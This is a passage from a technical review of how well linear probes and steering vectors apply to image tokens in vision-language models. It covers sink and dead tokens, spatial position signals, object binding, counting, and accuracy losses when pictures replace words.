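| Design choice | Claim most affected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP connector | Linear readability | Weak: LLaVA's tokens lose little, and nobody compared a linear connector on the same measures |
| Resampler or merged patches | Linear readability of single regions | Strong for resamplers, because it follows from the design; weak on how much information disappears |
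| Mixtures of word embeddings | Shared directions, possibly for the better | Moderate for document scores; no direct test of directions |
| Encoder trained without language | Linear sufficiency for exact names | Moderate: two studies agree on captions, but they use different encoders and connectors |
| Tuning the language model | Shared directions | Moderate that some directions turn; weak on how many, and on whether text tools miss them |
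| Cross-attention | Linear readability and shared directions | Strong that image-token tools no longer apply; little measurement of directions |
| Features injected at several layers | Layer-to-layer linearity | Strong in principle; the practical effect varies between models |
| Codebook tokens, trained from scratch | Linear readability at image positions | Strong for Chameleon, mixed for Emu3 |
| One vocabulary for images and text | Shared directions, supposedly for the better | Weak: the positive results are for DNA, and two image models keep the modalities apart |

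## Image tokens and image content that linear tools misread

Within a single model, linear tools work better on some image tokens and some kinds of content than on others. Researchers usually apply the same probe or steering vector to every image token, or to their average. In LLaVA-1.5, however, many image tokens are nearly the same whatever the picture shows.

### Sink, dead and alive tokens

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* distinguishes three types of image token among those that enter LLaVA-1.5-7B. It groups the tokens by cosine similarity, compares the groups across photographs, and then labels them with EmbedLens, a version of the embedding lens.

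- *Sink tokens* are almost identical in every image. Some have unusually long vectors in CLIP's last layer, and their average in one image has a cosine above 0.99 with their average in any other. Others attract a large share of the language model's attention whatever the question is. The nearest vocabulary entries are fragments such as "igh" and "jav".
- *Dead tokens* make up about 30% of the total. They also barely vary between images, but the text pays them little attention, less than 8% for all of them together.
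- *Alive tokens* are the remaining 60% or so. They vary with the image and lie closer to the word embeddings.

To find out which tokens matter, the researchers removed each type from the input and tested the model on four kinds of task.

| Tokens removed | Average score | Locating objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| Sink tokens | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Dead tokens | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| As many alive tokens as there are dead ones | 50.1 | 48.5 |

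Removing either the sink tokens or the dead tokens therefore doesn't hurt performance, and removing the dead ones helps the model locate objects. Each type was removed in a separate run, so it is plausible but untested that all 40% can be dropped together.

A token can be alive without being close to a word that names its content. Only about 2% of tokens inside an object's bounding box had the object's label among their five nearest words at the input, and about 10% did after layer 7. LatentLens used a looser standard and found 55–62% of tokens interpretable in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. That is close to the share of alive tokens, but neither study checked whether the interpretable tokens are the alive ones.

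The three types may occur only in models built on CLIP. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has the same clusters, but Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL do not. LLaVA-NeXT also uses CLIP, so the averages that Rajaram and colleagues probed and steered with probably included many tokens unrelated to the photograph.

### How a few tokens distort an average

Suppose every meaningful token is (1, 0) in a picture of a horse and (−1, 0) in a picture of a cow, and both pictures also contain copies of a constant token, (0, 10).

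| Constant tokens out of 10 | Horse average | Cow average | Cosine between them | Horse minus cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | (2, 0) |
| 4 in both pictures | (0.6, 4) | (−0.6, 4) | 0.96 | (1.2, 0) |
| 5 with the horse, 4 with the cow | (0.5, 5) | (−0.6, 4) | 0.97 | (1.1, 1) |

With four constant tokens in each picture, the token averages for two opposite concepts have a cosine similarity close to 1. The constant part cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so the difference still points in the right direction, but it is 40% shorter than it would be without the constant tokens. One extra constant token in the horse picture rotates the difference by 42 degrees. If horse pictures tend to have plain backgrounds, and plain backgrounds produce more constant tokens, a steering vector from "cow" to "horse" would partly point towards plain backgrounds.

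A single very long token can distort a linear analysis as much. If 575 tokens of length 1 point in unrelated directions and one more token has length 100, the average of all 576 has a cosine of 0.97 with the long token. The long token also accounts for about 94% of the variance, so it would dominate any layer-to-layer score.

Sinks can distort single coordinates too. The paper counts a token as a sink of the language model if one of two specific coordinates is at least 20 times the token's root-mean-square value. At a width of 4,096, that coordinate accounts for at least about 10% of the token's squared length.

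A researcher can avoid most of these errors by dropping tokens that stay the same across unrelated images, scaling the others to length 1, and averaging only over the patches that show the object. This scaling should be used only for analysis, not on the tokens fed to the model. When the paper's experiment shrank image tokens to a hundredth of their length before feeding them to LLaVA-1.5, the early layers changed them much as they change text, which confirms that the tokens' length had limited how much those layers changed them. But the model also understood images less well. The paper concludes that the connector makes tokens long so that they pass through the early layers unaltered. A simpler explanation for the poorer understanding is that the language model had trained on long image tokens, so shrinking them a hundredfold would probably have hurt it in any case.

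### Why adding up concepts loses left and right

Cleaning up the tokens does not help with content that depends on how objects are arranged. If an image's representation is the sum of a vector for "cube", one for "sphere" and one for "left of", then "a cube is left of a sphere" and "a sphere is left of a cube" have the same representation, so no tool, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

Marking each token with its position does not solve this if one then averages the tokens. Write the token at position $p$ as $x_p=s_p+\psi(p)$, where $s_p$ stands for the content and $\psi(p)$ for the position. The average is

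$$\frac1N\sum_p x_p=\frac1N\sum_p s_p+\frac1N\sum_p\psi(p),$$

and the last term is the same for every image of a given size. For example, let a cube be (1, 0, 0) and a sphere (0, 1, 0), and let the position add 1 to the third coordinate on the left and subtract 1 on the right. With the cube on the left, the tokens are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). With the sphere on the left, they are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). Both pairs add up to (1, 1, 0). The same loss may explain why Zeng and colleagues' left/right vectors hardly worked.

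The tokens still contain the answer. A linear probe for "cube" applied only to the left-hand token is always correct, so this content is linear after conditioning on position. Relations are also linear in the positions of the named objects, once those positions are available. If the cube is at horizontal position $x_c$ and the sphere at $x_s$, the cube is on the left when $x_s-x_c>0$. The nonlinear step is looking up a position by the object's name, which attention can do because its weights depend on the content of the tokens.

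Real encoders also mix content and position before the tokens reach the language model. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) analyses an idealised encoder with just two patches, A and B. Many encoders mark position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so the attention between two patches depends on an angle $m\theta$ that grows with their distance $m$. Moving A from one side of B to the other reverses the sign of the angle. Let $z$ be the complex number that describes how well the horizontal parts of A's query and B's key match. A's updated vectors in the two arrangements then differ by

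$$2\,\mathrm{Im}(z)\,\sin(m\theta)\,v_B$$

up to sign, where $v_B$ is the vector that B passes on. So the difference between left and right points along the *other object's* content, and its size depends on both objects. In this simplified setting, which leaves out the normalisation of attention weights, no fixed vector stands for "left of".

### Positions attached to an object's name

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found evidence that models do look up positions and then represent them linearly. They placed rendered objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid on random backgrounds, asked whether the object was there, and recorded the state $\phi$ at the object's name in the question. For each object $o$ they subtracted the average over the 16 cells, then averaged the result over all $N$ objects:

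$$\Delta(i,j)=\frac1N\sum_{o}\big[\phi(o;i,j)-\bar\phi(o)\big].$$

The subtraction removes object-specific information, leaving a component specific to the cell, which they call a *spatial ID*. They extracted spatial IDs from 11 models. In the middle layers, the IDs formed a rough grid when projected onto one horizontal and one vertical direction, and the word "left" lay nearer the left-hand IDs.

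To test whether models use these IDs, Kang and colleagues added them to the model's state at the object's name while it answered questions about real photographs. The ID chosen as most likely to reverse the answer did so in about 64% of cases for the median model, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. As described, though, the procedure scales each ID to five times the length of the state it is added to. At that strength the original state contributes little, which may be why random vectors reversed so many answers. A test with IDs at their natural length would be better evidence of how models normally work.

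Two other results don't depend on that scaling. When LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2-Vision answered incorrectly, the IDs at the objects' names tended to be wrong too. And when Kang and colleagues substituted states from a mirrored photograph, substitutions at the image tokens changed the answer only in early layers, while those at the objects' names changed it only in a narrow band of middle layers. A researcher who looked for a "left" direction at image positions in layer 20 could therefore find none, even though the model had a usable one elsewhere.

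Averaging over objects also discards any part of the position signal that depends on the object, such as the one in the two-patch derivation, so the IDs contain only the part that all objects share.

### Where image tokens get their position

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, traced the position signal back to the vision encoder. Without changing the pixels, they mirrored the encoder's position code, which marks the column each patch is in. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, 84–93% of answers to left–right questions then matched the answers for a flipped photograph. Mirroring the horizontal positions that the language model assigns to image tokens changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been right for both the original and flipped photographs.

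Some of that 84–93% comes from disrupting the code in general, not from mirroring it. With two possible answers, any changed answer is the opposite one, and shifting the code by half an image also flipped most answers. But when Cui and colleagues scrambled the columns at random, scrambles that reversed the order of the two objects flipped 19–31 percentage points more answers than those that kept it. With four possible answers, the mirrored code turned 72–95% of answers into the opposite relation, such as "left" into "right", though a similar share of the answers changed by the half-image shift also became the opposite relation.

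This evidence does not test linearity, but it shows that the encoder puts information about left and right mainly in the content of the image tokens rather than in their order. Shuffling the tokens is therefore not a good control for whether a probe reads position.

Locating an object precisely also takes some processing inside the language model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports on two versions of LLaVA-1.5, one retrained without attention among image tokens and the other without the small networks at image positions. Scores on general questions fell by less than a point, but accuracy at locating objects fell from 54.0% to 37.2% in one version and to 50.6% in the other. The paper's two tables disagree about which version had the larger drop. Either way, linear analysis of the input tokens alone would miss part of what the model uses for this task.

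Results on depth also support linearity. According to Cui and colleagues, Zou and Marttinen found that a linear probe on two objects' image tokens can identify which object is nearer, even when a misleading cue makes the model answer incorrectly. Adding the probe's direction to those tokens shifted the answers. However, models often treat objects higher in the picture as farther away. Mirroring the vertical position code changed 43.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's depth answers, compared with 19.7% for the horizontal code. In LLaVA-1.5, Kang and colleagues found that moving a spatial ID up or down changed answers about depth as well as height. (Their text is inconsistent about whether "above" goes with "front" or with "behind".) A depth probe may therefore be detecting height unless the test images separate the two.

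### Which patches belong together

Two deer standing side by side belong to the same category and have similar texture. To count or describe them separately, a model has to represent which patches belong to the same animal. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decide whether two patches $x$ and $y$ show the same object. Their linear probe computes $w\cdot x+w\cdot y+b$, and their quadratic probe computes $x^\top My+b$, where $M$ is a trained matrix.

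The quadratic probe was much more accurate from the middle layers on. In the large version of DINOv2 it reached 90.2%, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It reached 84.2% in an encoder trained on category labels and 82.9% in CLIP, but only 76.3% in MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Li and colleagues conclude that the encoders represent sameness quadratically.

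The linear probe's failure is little evidence about how the encoder represents each object, because "same" is not a linear relation. Suppose patches of one deer have the value 1 and patches of the other have −1. A linear probe with weight $w$ on each patch and bias $b$ gives $2w+b$ or $-2w+b$ for two patches of the same deer and $b$ for patches of different deer. Since $b$ lies between the other two scores, no threshold separates "same" from "different", even though each patch's value identifies its deer. The product $xy$ of the two patches' values does separate them, since it is 1 for the same deer and −1 for different deer.

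The quadratic probe also becomes linear when one patch, $x$, is held fixed. The score is then $(M^\top x)\cdot y+b$, a linear probe on $y$ for "belongs to the same object as this patch". An exactly linear connector of full rank preserves this. Linear tools can therefore pair patches by object, but each object needs its own probe direction, which has to be computed from the image itself.

A same-object probe can also succeed by relying on distance, since neighbouring patches usually show the same object. Li and colleagues found that a probe for object categories did worse, so category alone is unlikely to explain their result. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) points out that object size, category and the distance between patches are correlated in natural images, and its method adjusts for them. Without such adjustments, part of the 90.2% could come from distance.

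Matching colours to objects raises the same problem as telling left from right. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same concepts, so a model that represents each input as an unordered set of concepts cannot distinguish them. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that CLIP has this weakness when it compares images with text, but not within either one alone. If so, a failed match between image and caption vectors does not show that the image vector lacks the pairing.

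Separate patch tokens should make it easier to pair "red" with "cube", because both can be at the same place, but the model may still take the colour from elsewhere. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, a model called a small digit green, and still did after the researchers coloured the digit blue. Its answer changed when they changed the colour around the digit. EmbedLens found no word related to green at the digit's own patch in any layer. A correct colour answer is therefore weak evidence that the object's own tokens contain its colour.

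Role errors are also common. Cui and colleagues swapped the two objects in questions their models had answered incorrectly, which should reverse the answer. The models gave the same answer in 64–93% of these cases. They may fail to connect the relation to the right object or fail to find one of the objects, and the swap test does not show which.

### Counting and small text

Averaging a "horse" feature over all patches measures how much of the picture horses cover. The average is the same for one horse that fills 60 patches as for three horses that fill 20 patches each. Counting becomes possible if the model represents which patches belong to the same object. If every patch contributes 1 divided by the number of patches in its object, each object's contributions add up to 1, and the total is the number of objects. But the division makes this count a nonlinear function of the tokens.

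Experiments suggest that counting depends on position, though they don't test linear readability directly. Mirroring the horizontal position code lowered the two Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy on counting questions by 16 and 18 points, and mirroring the vertical code lowered it by 23 and 26 points. Flipping the photograph had no effect. The loss may come from a mismatch, since mirroring the code reverses the arrangement of the patches but not the shapes inside them. With LiMBeR's linear connector, GPT-J counted worse with an image than without one, but that could reflect what the connector had learned to pass on rather than how the encoder represents number.

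*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* includes a small test using objects that each fit inside a single patch. The model recognised six of these objects and gave both the right colour and the right number for five of them. One image token can therefore hold several facts in a form the language model can use. Six objects are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the result does not show that each fact has its own direction.

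Written words, like scenes, depend on order, since "dog" and "god" contain the same letters. When Cui and colleagues mirrored the horizontal position code, the model read no printed word correctly, and 32–34% of its readings began with the first letters of the word spelled backwards, compared with 3–4% for a control word. The code evidently helps to order the letters. In the one-patch test, the model could read "Jack" but not "tT" or "gb". The paper's explanation is that "Jack" is one vocabulary entry and each of the others is two. Familiarity could explain the result equally well, and testing rare single-entry strings would help to decide between the two explanations.

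### Adversarial images and swapped words

Rajaram and colleagues report that the linear directions they found are an unnatural basis for describing adversarial image changes.

Models fail much more broadly when pictures replace words. *TokenSwap* takes 1,516 multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and substitutes generated pictures for words such as "cards" or "gas tank", with an average of 4.6 pictures per question. All 42 models tested did worse with the pictures, losing between 4.2 and 47.4 percentage points, with an average loss of 19.6. Models trained to reason before answering lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

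Image representations may still be a linear transformation of text representations, because noise can lower accuracy even when the relation is linear. Suppose the word "ace" has the value 1 and "king" has −1, and a picture of either card has the same value as its word plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible guess is then right 84% of the time, and the guesses for all four pictures in a question are right only half the time. Accuracy can also be high when the relation is nonlinear. If an encoder turned the values 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 8 and 27, every picture would still identify its word.

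Ambiguous pictures alone could cause a sizeable loss. Two people identifying the intended concept from four options were right 92% and 89% of the time. At 90% per picture, a person would identify every picture in a question with 4.6 pictures only about 62% of the time, although one mistake doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The test is also sensitive because the researchers kept only questions that a Gemini model answered correctly with the words and incorrectly without them.

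In one control, adding blank white pictures to the original text changed accuracy by no more than a point, so the longer input did not cause the loss. In another, replacing the words with pictures of the written words reduced accuracy much less than replacing them with natural pictures did. Pictures of written words go through the same encoder and connector, so the main difficulty seems to be recognising what a natural picture stands for in the question.

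Researchers could test for nonlinearity by fitting a matrix from the image tokens of some concepts to the embeddings of the replaced words, then applying it to pictures of other concepts and asking the questions again. They could compare the results with those of a small nonlinear network trained on the same pairs. If only the network restored the lost accuracy, that would be evidence of a nonlinear relation. If neither did, the pictures or the encoder may not supply the missing information.
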